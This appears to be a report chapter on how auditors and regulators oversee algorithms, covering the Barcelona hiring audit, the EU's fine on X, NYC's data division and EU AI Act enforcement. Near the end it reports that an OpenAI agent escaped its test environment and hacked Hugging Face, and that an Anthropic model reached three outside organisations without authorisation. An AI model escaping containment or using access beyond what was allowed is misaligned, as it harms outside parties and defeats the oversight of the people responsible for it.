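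State audit offices can't fine an agency or order it to switch off an algorithm. They report to the public and to elected politicians, who decide what to do. In the Netherlands, all six algorithms that failed an audit in 2022 initially stayed in use. By contrast, the tax authority stopped using its risk model because the model did not comply with data protection law, and a court ruled against the legislation behind SyRI. Auditors can still provide evidence for a regulator or a court. Giving them the power to stop systems would not always help the public. For example, without its risk model, the tax authority needed more staff to check applications.

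Much of the Dutch auditors' work relied on skills they already had from years of checking government IT systems. The 2022 report doesn't mention special training or recruitment. At least two people assessed each algorithm, and the whole team compared the results for consistency. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an article in a journal for state audit offices, describes how the Court also tried out the framework in its 2021 audit. A detailed list of questions helps general auditors examine contracts, access rights and privacy documents. To measure bias in outcomes, they would also need statisticians and data on the people affected. Some regulators have hired technical teams for such work.

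Audit offices also have limited reach over private suppliers. The Dutch identity office had outsourced its passport photo algorithm without clear agreements about how the algorithm worked. Neither the identity office nor the Court could tell which features of a photograph the software used, or whether it rejected people of some nationalities more often.

### The audit of Barcelona's employment agency

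An audit of Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that belongs to the city council, had the same problem. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined how the agency finds candidates for employers. Galdón-Clavell, who works for the audit firm Eticas, carried out the audit with EU research funding and the agency's cooperation.

An employer sends Barcelona Activa a vacancy, and an analyst turns it into search terms and filters for TalentClue, a private company's recruitment platform, which returns a list of candidates. The analyst chooses a shortlist, and the employer makes the final decision. Galdón-Clavell divided this process into seven stages and analysed about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

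Overall, the results for men and women looked fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which works out to an impact ratio of about 0.93. The shortlists for different kinds of jobs were less even:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
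| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

So women did about as well as men for part-time and low-paid jobs, but worse for full-time and better-paid ones. The audit also found no candidates aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. They may not have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the data.

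These gaps are a good reason to investigate but don't prove discrimination. The data didn't include candidates' skills or experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not compare equally qualified men and women. Men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.89%, higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands, so the salary figures seem to leave out many records. The gap between men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, so the five-year averages may exaggerate the recent problem.

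TalentClue did not disclose how it matched and ranked candidates, how much weight it gave each factor, or whether it had tested its own system for bias. Neither the auditor nor Barcelona Activa could get this information. There was also no record of the candidates left out of the search results, so Galdón-Clavell couldn't check whether the platform had passed over suitable women.

But the supplier caused only part of the uncertainty. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and Barcelona Activa did not record when they did so, what search terms they used or why they rejected people. It also did not systematically collect employers' final decisions. Even with TalentClue's code, the auditor could not have determined how much of the gap came from the software and how much from the analysts.

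### Contract terms that make a system auditable

A government body can secure access to information about a system before buying it, while the supplier still wants the sale. This matters because governments buy a large share of their AI. In 2024, Dutch organisations had bought 83 of the 287 systems they were using or testing. The Court recommends that agencies agree on an algorithm's objectives and risks in the contract and continuously check that the supplier keeps to those terms. Galdón-Clavell wants public bodies to insist on enough documents, data and test results for an independent audit before they start using a system.

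The Dutch and Spanish cases suggest some specific terms:

| Contract term | Problem it would address |
|---|---|
| A measurable purpose and regular performance reports | The Dutch identity office couldn't check whether its photo software still did its job |
| A description of the factors the system uses, and the supplier's own bias tests | TalentClue disclosed neither |
| Records of searches, filters and excluded candidates | Nobody could reconstruct how Barcelona's shortlists came about |
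| Proof that security measures work | Dutch agencies lacked this for algorithms they had outsourced |
| A right for independent auditors and the state audit office to inspect and test the system | Auditors could see no more than the agency itself |

The Dutch agency that collects traffic fines shows that such agreements can work. It relies on the vehicle registration authority for owners' details, has a written agreement on the quality of that service, and regularly checks its availability, performance and faults. But the registration authority is also a public body. A private supplier may charge more for access or refuse to reveal trade secrets, and a small agency may have little bargaining power. If all agencies used the same terms, suppliers would find them harder to refuse.

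## Regulators that build their own technical teams

State audit offices have little reach over private companies. Regulators can demand those companies' records, but they need staff who can test software and interpret what the companies provide. The European Commission has had an in-house team for this since 2023, and its tests apparently contributed to the €120 million fine on X in December 2025. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) announced its own team in September 2026, the same month the delivery company DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million over underpaid workers.

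### The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency

The European Commission launched the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) in April 2023, four months before the Digital Services Act (DSA) began to apply to X and other very large platforms. The act made the Commission responsible for judging how these companies recommend and moderate content, but few of its officials had worked with the software that does this. According to ECAT's *About ECAT* (2026), the team inspects algorithmic systems, runs technical tests and advises on how regulators and researchers can access data. It also does longer-term research, such as how to measure systemic risks.

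ECAT belongs to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, which gives its engineers scientific colleagues and a research career. The officials who run the investigations work in a different department, DG Connect. The Law Society of Ireland's *European Commission to set up algorithmic transparency unit* (2022) reported that ECAT would be based in Seville, with more staff in Brussels and in Ispra, Italy. Some of the engineers therefore work a long way from the lawyers who need their help.

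The original plan for the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) was to have 30 to 40 people, and more than 500 applied in the first recruitment drive, according to Technology Times. ECAT has since advertised for a data scientist to help enforce the Digital Services Act and for specialists in auditing and evaluation, according to its news page. It wants legal, economic and ethical expertise as well as technical skills.

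Even a team of 40 would be small, because the Commission supervises more than two dozen very large services. An even split would give each service fewer than two people, whereas FTI Consulting used ten for its 2024 audit of X alone. ECAT therefore can't repeat the yearly audits, and the Commission has to choose a few problems on a few platforms to examine.

### The supervisory fee and the Commission's powers

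The platforms pay for this supervision through an annual fee. The DSA caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income, so a company that earned €10 billion would pay at most €5 million, and one that made a loss would pay nothing. Meta has objected that profitable companies pay for the supervision of unprofitable ones. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fees charged to Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out the method for calculating them in the wrong kind of legal act, but gave the Commission time to correct the mistake.

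A platform that pays this fee has much less influence than one that pays a contracted auditor, because it can't take its money to a more lenient regulator. The arrangement resembles the common pool in the trial of environmental auditors, who reported more accurately when the firms they audited no longer paid them directly.

The Commission can demand documents and data, order a platform to explain its algorithms, interview people who consent, and inspect a company's offices. A case usually moves from requests for information to a formal investigation, preliminary findings, and a final decision that can include a fine (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A company can avoid the fine by making binding commitments to change, which Peers compares to a settlement. TikTok did this in December 2025, just as the Commission announced its fine on X (Bernard 2025, *Platforms Report to EU Regulators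 Under DSA*).

### The investigation of X

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how the Commission built its case:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 October 2023 | The Commission sends X its first formal request for information |
| 18 December 2023 | It opens an investigation |
| December 2023 to June 2024 | It sends four more requests, interviews outside experts, tests X's systems and meets X's representatives four times |
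| 12 July 2024 | It issues preliminary findings of three violations |
| 5–9 August 2024 | X's outside advisers read the Commission's file |
| 26 September 2024 | X replies to the findings |
| 5 December 2025 | The Commission fines X €120 million |

The process took almost two years from the opening of the investigation. The Commission had most of its technical evidence after seven months, so more engineers would probably not have shortened the remaining 17 months by much.

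X must pay €45 million of the fine for misleading users with its blue checkmark. The checkmark had once meant that Twitter had verified an account, but X now sold it to subscribers. Another €35 million is for faults in X's public archive of advertisements, and €40 million is for obstructing researchers who wanted public data. The Commission left the harder questions of systemic risk and illegal content for a separate decision.

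### How the staff tested the advertisement archive

The technical work is clearest in the part of the decision about X's advertising archive. The DSA requires very large platforms to keep a searchable public record of their advertisements so that outsiders can look for scams or covert political campaigns. The decision relies on a "technical analysis" of X's archive and credits ECAT with screenshots from it, so ECAT probably did the analysis or helped with it.

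Anyone who wanted a report from X's archive had to choose one advertiser, one EU country and a period, then wait three minutes and 20 seconds. The Commission's staff found that the user's browser sent X a request every two seconds to check whether the report was ready, and that X delivered it only after the hundredth request. When the staff sent the 100 requests in quick succession, the report arrived within a few seconds, even for advertisers with hundreds of advertisements.

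This simple test mattered legally because the Commission can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent violation, and the test showed that the delay came from the tool's design. X confirmed in writing that every report took the same time, although it told users on its website that the time depended on their search. X later blamed technical constraints and argued that a faster system would be expensive, which is hard to believe when the existing one could deliver a report in seconds.

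The delay made large studies impractical. A researcher who wanted to compare 500 advertisers in all 27 EU countries would need 13,500 reports. Requesting them one after another would take 750 hours, or just over 31 days.

Some advertisements were also missing from the archive. On 7 May 2024 the staff downloaded a report on one large advertiser in Germany and found more than 260 advertisements. On 13 June a report for the same period was empty, although X had to keep each advertisement in the archive for a year after last showing it. In a separate study, a French research institute took a random sample of 250 of the 31,362 advertisements that 151 users in France had seen, and found only 58% of the sample in the archive.

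X objected that this sample was very limited. The sample included enough advertisements, because a random sample of 250 has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and even allowing for that error, X's archive would have lacked more than a third of the advertisements these users saw. X's objection is stronger when applied to the users, since 151 people in France may not be typical of the whole EU. But the German test supports the same conclusion, and X had to keep a reliable archive in every country.

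The DSA also requires platforms to let other software search the archive through an API. When the staff repeatedly tried to use X's API, they got an error message, even with an account that cost $100 a month. CheckFirst, a research company, had reported the problem to X in November 2023. X said that the cause was a bug, which it fixed on 13 July 2024, one day after the Commission's preliminary findings.

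X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, had encountered the same fault. It reported in its 2024 audit that it could not use the API, but still gave X a positive conclusion on the archive, which X later cited in its defence. The European Commission replied that it did not have to accept an audit "at face-value" and that the failed API test alone pointed to a violation. A regulator without technical staff would have found it harder to overrule the auditor.

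### What the tests could not reach

Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, notes that outside researchers could in principle have reproduced most of the results. The Commission tested the archive with little more than black-box access. It also interviewed outside researchers and transparency groups and used their studies, which had found many of the faults first. In-house staff could repeat those tests, record their dates, and present the results to X in a formal request that X had to answer.

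Other evidence came from within the company. X's reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application for a checkmark, and X had rejected 95.8% of researchers' applications for data by May 2024. An outside auditor could have suspected both problems but would have struggled to measure them.

The case is weak evidence of whether ECAT can assess a recommender system, because anyone with a browser and some programming skill can time a download. To show that a video feed harms children, its staff would need to know how the feed works, what the company's own experiments found, and how children would have behaved with a different design. Fabbri suggests that a case about the addictive features of TikTok's feed may need investigative tools that the Commission did not use against X.

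The decision also leaves part of the follow-up to a contracted auditor. X had 60 working days to report its plans for the checkmark and 90 to submit an action plan on the archive and researchers' access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The action plan had to include an independent audit of the changes and name the auditor. X had already replaced an auditor that had criticized it, but a lenient auditor would help it less here, because the Commission's staff can easily repeat their own tests.

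### The Commission's decisions in 2026

The Commission imposed larger fines and took on harder subjects in 2026. In July it fined the marketplace AliExpress €550 million for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products, the Commission's biggest DSA penalty at the time (Stan (2026), in *AliExpress fine*). It had already fined Temu, another Chinese marketplace (Chávarri (2026), in *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*).

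That month, the Commission also objected to the design of Instagram and Facebook. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists infinite scrolling, autoplaying videos, notifications and personalised recommendations among the features the Commission considered addictive.

On 3 December the European Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* says that EU users saw millions of these advertisements billions of times. Meta can still reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

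The findings on scams concern Meta's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, so the Commission is now reaching conclusions on questions that contracted auditors avoided. It is unclear how much ECAT contributed to these cases. Counting how often users saw scam advertisements is still easier than estimating how many scams a better safeguard would have prevented.

### New York City's Research and Analytics Division

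DCWP is a much smaller regulator with a wider range of work, from subscription traps to sick pay. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, announced the Research and Analytics Division in September 2026, nine months after the State Comptroller criticised the agency's weak enforcement of the hiring law. Sam Krinsky leads the division, which was still hiring data scientists when the city announced it, according to *NYC Announces Historic $115M DoorDash Settlement for 260,000 Delivery Workers* (2026).

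The city says the division was at the forefront of the DoorDash investigation. DCWP found that the company had underpaid delivery workers, paid some of them late, and left some trip and waiting time out of its minimum-pay calculations (Law360's *DoorDash To Pay $131.5M To Settle NYC Delivery Pay Probe*).

A simplified example shows why this needs data analysis. Suppose a company owes a worker at least $20 for each hour of trips and waiting. The worker is active for 30 hours in a week, but the company's software counts only 25, so the company pays $500 instead of $600. The payslip looks correct because $500 for 25 hours is $20 an hour. To find the missing $100, an investigator has to rebuild the worker's hours from the start and end times of each trip and wait, then repeat this for every worker and week.

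About $115 million of the settlement goes to roughly 260,000 workers, an average of about $440 each, but the payments vary widely. DoorDash puts the median at around $48, while about 4,000 workers will receive more than $5,000 (Wuthmann, 2026, *DoorDash to pay $131.5 million to delivery workers, admitting it ‘screwed up’*). The half of the workers with the smallest payments will therefore share at most about $6 million, or 5% of the money. If the city had divided the total equally, it would have overpaid most workers and greatly underpaid those who had lost the most.

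The division's share of the credit is hard to judge. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* also says that the division helped recover the money, but public accounts of the settlement don't describe its analysis. DCWP could win large cases before it had the division, as in December 2025, when Starbucks agreed to pay about $35 million over workers' schedules. DoorDash also admitted that it had "screwed up", though it said the mistakes were unintentional.

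The settlement's terms may prove more useful than the original analysis. DoorDash must give the city its pay data every month for three years, and the division is developing software that will let workers send the agency their own trip and earnings records. Staff could then compare the two and investigate discrepancies, such as a worker's phone showing 30 hours when DoorDash's file shows 25. Guidehouse had no second source to check against when it reviewed Meta's housing advertisements.

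### The gap in hiring software

There is no public sign that the division has worked on hiring software. The recent priorities WilmerHale describes are mostly about prices, subscriptions, customer service and workers' pay.

Enforcing the pay rules against DoorDash was easier than enforcing the hiring law. The city sets a minimum rate of pay, so a shortfall is a violation and the remedy is the missing amount, but the hiring law sets no minimum impact ratio. DoorDash was also a single company with records on all of its workers, whereas the hiring law covers an unknown number of employers, each of which decides whether the law applies to its software.

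The division could still make that law much easier to enforce. Cornell's students spent up to 195 hours in total searching employers' websites for published audits. Software could repeat most of that search every month and flag audits that were missing, out of date or mathematically impossible, such as those with impact ratios above 1. DCWP's commissioner can also issue subpoenas. If the agency obtained customer lists from the main vendors of hiring software, its staff could compare them with the published audits and question employers that appeared in only one of the two.

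This would show investigators which employers to ask, but not whether an employer relied on a score heavily enough for the law to apply.

### What a technical team needs

Public bodies rarely match the salaries of the companies they regulate, but they can offer other attractions, such as access to data that no university could get and the chance to change how a product works. ECAT's 500 applications suggest that many people find this appealing, though it's unclear how many applicants had the right skills or would have accepted the pay. A few specialists can also be cheap compared with the sums at stake. DoorDash's penalties and costs came to more than $16 million, enough to pay 80 data scientists $200,000 each for a year, though a city may well spend the money on something else.

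**Engineers and lawyers on the same case.** A data scientist who joins a case at the end may find that the lawyers requested the wrong records. In the X case, the lawyers had to decide what the law meant by a "searchable" archive before anyone could test X's archive, and they couldn't argue that the artificial delay was deliberate until the engineers had found it. The Commission asked X about the delay in December 2023, four days after opening the investigation.

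The Commission set up a secure data room at its offices, where X's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts could read its full file from nine to six for five working days. They could write a report for X, which the Commission checked for business secrets and other confidential information before X received it. This protected third parties' information while letting X challenge the evidence. X still complained that the procedure had damaged its right to defend itself, and the Commission later released 33 of the documents outside the room.

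The company's advisers found earlier drafts of interview notes and used them to argue that the Mozilla Foundation and CheckFirst had never meant their study of advertisement archives as a test of legal compliance. The European Commission answered that it could rely on any relevant evidence and that its own tests mattered more. In-house engineers therefore have to keep dated records of every test, including the failed ones, and assume that the company's experts will eventually read them.

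The DSA lets the Commission appoint outside experts and auditors to assist with inspections and monitoring. Outside help makes sense for short jobs that need rare skills, such as knowledge of one type of chip, or for a sudden increase in work. Contracting out the main judgement about whether a company broke the law is riskier. EY, Deloitte and KPMG audit most of the large platforms, so a regulator that hired one of them might be asking it to contradict its own work for a client. The regulator's own team also needs enough expertise to notice when a contractor has done a poor job.

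**A regulator also needs a way to keep what it learns.** When a lone specialist leaves, the regulator may lose the only person who understands its tests. Shared code and written methods reduce that risk. So do regular data deliveries like DoorDash's, because each month's analysis can reuse the last one. Publication helps too. Outside researchers can now check and copy the Commission's methods in the X case because the decision is public. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released it in January 2026 (Jahangir and Hendrix, *EU Decision Behind €120m Fine on Musk's X Released by US Lawmakers*, 2026), and the Commission published it in May (MLex, *X's EU digital services law fine decision published*, 2026).

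### The Federal Trade Commission and the effect of politics

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) appointed its first chief technologist, the computer scientist Edward Felten, in 2010, long before ECAT existed. In February 2023 it opened an Office of Technology to support its investigations and advise on policy. Levine was then running the agency's consumer protection bureau under its chair, Lina Khan.

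Both left after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. In March Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. In May the new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress he planned to cut the staff to about 1,100, from about 1,300 the previous autumn. It is unclear how many technologists the agency still had by late 2026. Congress never passed the 2022 bill that would have given the FTC 75 new posts.

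The change of leadership also affected what the remaining staff worked on. Ferguson, for example, closed the FTC's earlier study of pricing tools. The agency still uses its power to demand information, and in October 2026 it ordered Instacart and eight other companies to answer questions about data, software and experiments. But the answers will be of limited use unless somebody at the FTC can tell whether they are complete and accurate.

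New York City gained from the federal retreat when Levine brought his experience to DCWP. But a later mayor could cut the city's team as quickly as Zohran Mamdani expanded it. DoorDash will keep sending monthly data for three years, and the city will need analysts to read it.

The Commission's technical work is better protected because the DSA requires the Commission to supervise the platforms and makes them pay for it, so the money does not depend entirely on a yearly political decision. But the cases themselves still face political pressure. The US government has attacked the DSA as censorship and denounced the fine on X, as Bernard describes.

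AliExpress's fine was more than four times as large as X's, but the two cases are too different to establish that the Commission is more cautious with American companies. AliExpress had failed to stop sales of dangerous products, while X's violations concerned a misleading badge and access to information. The Commission also reduced X's fine because it was the first under a new law. The final decisions on Meta's scam advertisements and on X's systemic risks will be better evidence of how the Commission treats American companies.

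## Checks on deployed systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets public authorities in every EU country inspect AI products on the market and order companies to correct or withdraw them. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include software that ranks job applicants. The company that makes such a tool assesses it before selling it and monitors it afterwards. Unlike New York City's hiring law, the Act never requires an independent audit of these tools, so outside checks depend largely on the authorities.

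### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before that deadline. It delayed the rules for hiring tools by 16 months. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
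|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including hiring |
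| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Omnibus did not postpone the articles on monitoring and incident reports, but they cover only high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems don't apply to hiring until December 2027, so in practice the articles don't yet require a hiring company to monitor or report anything.

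Older tools get a further exemption. If a vendor first sells a CV-ranking tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same tool to new customers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. A rival that launches an identical tool in January 2028 must comply from the start. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, including changes that would reduce bias. Most hiring software probably changes too often for the exemption to last, but the vendor will usually be the first to judge whether a change is "significant".

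### The provider assesses its own tool

Suppose a company launches a CV-ranking tool in January 2028. In the Act's terms, the company is the "provider" and the employers that use the tool are "deployers". The tool can go through six kinds of check:

| Check | Who does it | Does it require an independent audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment before sale | The provider | No |
| Monitoring during use (Article 72) | The provider, partly with employers' data | No |
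| Reports of serious incidents (Article 73) | The provider, then the market surveillance authority | No |
| Inspection of documents, data and code (Article 74) | The market surveillance authority | No |
| Requests about discrimination and other rights (Article 77) | An equality body or similar, through the market surveillance authority | No |
| Orders to correct or withdraw | The market surveillance authority | No |

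*Article 43*, as published on the European Commission's website, lets the provider of a hiring tool carry out the conformity assessment by "internal control", without a notified body. Under this procedure, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the tool as the documents describe.

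Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, face a stricter rule. They need an outside assessment by a notified body if there are no official technical standards or substitute rules from the Commission, or if they haven't fully applied the ones that exist. The standards are late, so a facial recognition company could need an outside assessment, while a hiring company would still assess itself against only the Act's general requirements. The forensic laboratories that tested their own DNA software used a similarly vague standard, which all of them could pass.

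The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools without proposing a new law. It must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. If it does extend outside assessment, the provider might still choose its assessor, as biometric companies normally can.

The provider has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". But if a tool keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications. A tool that retrains every month on recruiters' choices could therefore rank people quite differently after two years without needing a new assessment.

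### Monitoring and incident reports

After the sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its lifetime and use them to judge whether the tool still complies, according to *CHAPTER IX*, law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the enforcement rules as they stood before the Omnibus. Under the original Act, a binding template for the monitoring plan was due by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the hiring rules apply.

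The provider can log every score, but the employer has the records of whom it interviewed and hired. If a recruiter raises the cut-off, the provider may not learn how that changed the results for women unless the employer shares those records. Article 72 mentions deployers' data only as something they "may" provide. Barcelona's employment agency did not record its analysts' searches, so it would have had little to share.

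The Omnibus lets employers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias. Providers of high-risk systems could already do so. The change could help employers avoid some of the gaps that weaken New York's audits. But a company that relies on this permission can't let other parties see the data, which may make it hard to use an outside auditor. The Omnibus also doesn't require employers to test for bias this way.

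A provider must report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days if someone has died, and two if the incident is a widespread infringement or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

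Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so illegal discrimination by a hiring tool can qualify. Discrimination is harder to notice than a death or a power cut, because it may be visible only in statistics that nobody has calculated. Even a provider that finds an impact ratio of 0.7 for women could argue that the male applicants were better qualified, so there was nothing to report. The Act doesn't set a ratio at which reporting becomes compulsory. The provider is the first to judge whether it must report, even though a report would expose it to an investigation.

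### What the authority can inspect

The authority can open an inspection on its own initiative, without waiting for a report, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to it. Under *Article 74* (European Commission), authorities have full access, remotely if appropriate, to a high-risk system's documentation and the data the provider used to train and test it.

To see the source code, the authority must show that it needs the code to assess compliance, and that tests using the documents and data have failed to establish whether the system complies. Starting with documents and data is sensible for most investigations of bias, since Goyal and colleagues found that more data improved estimates of group differences more than deeper access did. It's less suitable if the authority suspects that a company has rigged its test results, because the authority may lose time on evidence that the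 company controls.

Development data also can't show how employers used the scores. But the Act extends the authorities' general product-inspection powers to deployers, so the authorities can ask employers for information as well. The plaintiffs suing Workday have struggled to get such records.

National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also use the Act to get information. Originally they could ask for a provider's documents directly, but since the Omnibus they have to ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the provider or employer if necessary. The new text covers information as well as documents and is no longer limited to the listed high-risk uses. These bodies also keep any powers they have under other laws. If the documents aren't enough, they can ask the authority to organise a test of the system, but they can't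 make either request in a country without a working authority.

### Orders to correct or withdraw

If the authority finds that the CV-ranking tool breaks the rules, it can order the provider to correct the tool, withdraw it from sale or recall it. For software, a recall can mean disabling the tool for existing customers. The provider gets at most 15 working days to comply. If the provider does nothing, the authority can ban or restrict the tool in its own country and must inform the Commission and the other member states, which can object.

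Authorities can also act against a system that meets all the requirements but still presents a risk, and against systems that aren't on the high-risk list.

The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A vendor with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a vendor with a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €600,000. Rejected applicants receive none of this money and would still have to bring their own claims under discrimination law.

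### Which authority is in charge

Two very similar CV-ranking tools can have different supervisors. If a company builds its tool on another firm's general-purpose model, a national authority supervises the tool. If the company makes both the model and the tool, only the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises it. The AI Office also supervises the providers of AI built into very large online platforms, such as a candidate-ranking feature on LinkedIn. National authorities still supervise ordinary employers that use these tools.

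A national authority that suspects a company supervised by the AI Office can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office has four months to say whether it will. The Office may appoint outside experts and auditors to help. For AI built into a large platform, the Commission is supposed to begin with the platform's risk assessment and yearly audit under the Digital Services Act (DSA). A public investigation can therefore start from a contracted auditor's report, although many of these auditors have declined to reach conclusions on systemic risk.

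### How ready the national authorities are

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. A week before the deadline, not all of them had formally done so, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. In March 2026, the European Commission's list of single points of contact included only eight of the 27 countries, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. That spring, the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page listed Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. The decisions of the last three were not yet final. France and Germany were not listed, though they and others may have finished naming authorities since.

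*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, seems to show the opposite, reporting that every member state sent the Commission its list of authorities. The two counts probably measure different things. The Act lets bodies that already inspect products such as toys and medical devices also check the AI inside them, so a country can have dozens of authorities before it decides which one will coordinate them. An average of about 74 authorities per country could also make it harder for a rejected applicant to know where to complain.

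Neither number shows whether an authority can examine a hiring tool. The Commission's list doesn't give the authorities' staff numbers or budgets, and there seems to be no EU-wide figure for either. The Omnibus, adopted almost a year after the deadline, cites the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities" as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules.

### How the AI Office supervises general-purpose models

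The AI Office is also the only body that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies with the most capable models have extra duties to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. The Act doesn't require yearly independent audits of these models, although the DSA requires them for large platforms.

The AI Office can request documents and information from an AI model's provider. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, the office can evaluate the model itself, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

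*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before the enforcement powers began, explains what access this can involve. The European Commission can go far beyond black-box access and request the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the computers that run it. It can also request every level of access that the company's own employees have, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running.

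The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This partly addresses Casper and colleagues' concern that a developer who knows the test can alter the answers. The company would still know an evaluation was under way, and evaluators would need to confirm they had the same model as the public.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared owners, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The model's provider can object to an expert but can't choose a replacement, so experts have less reason to please the provider than auditors under the DSA have to please the platforms that hire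 them.

The Commission will have difficulty finding evaluators who are both experienced and independent, because many of the specialists who know how to test the most capable models learned by working with the companies that make them. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude someone who recently had a contract with one of these companies, so the Commission will sometimes have to choose between an experienced evaluator with industry ties and a more independent one who has never tested such a model.

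If the AI Office finds a problem, it can require the company to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious harm. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

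The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with the most capable models received extra questions about their duties on systemic risk. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that the requests had gone to more than 30 providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Some requests concerned safety, and others concerned copyright and training data.

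The AI Office also opened channels for public complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other firms' models. It appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

Two incidents from the summer have become the Act's first major test. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

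In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. One reason for doubt may be that OpenAI's agent was in a test environment, while most of the Act concerns AI that companies have put on the market.

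By early December, there was no public sign that the AI Office had used its power to evaluate a model, appointed outside experts to do so, or fined a provider. Four months is too short to judge the office on this record, since the Commission took seven months to reach preliminary findings against X on simpler questions.

Understaffing may become a more lasting problem. The unit that handles the new powers has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each provider that received a request in August, and roughly the size originally planned for the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency. From December 2027, the AI Office will also have to supervise high-risk tools that AI companies build on their own models.

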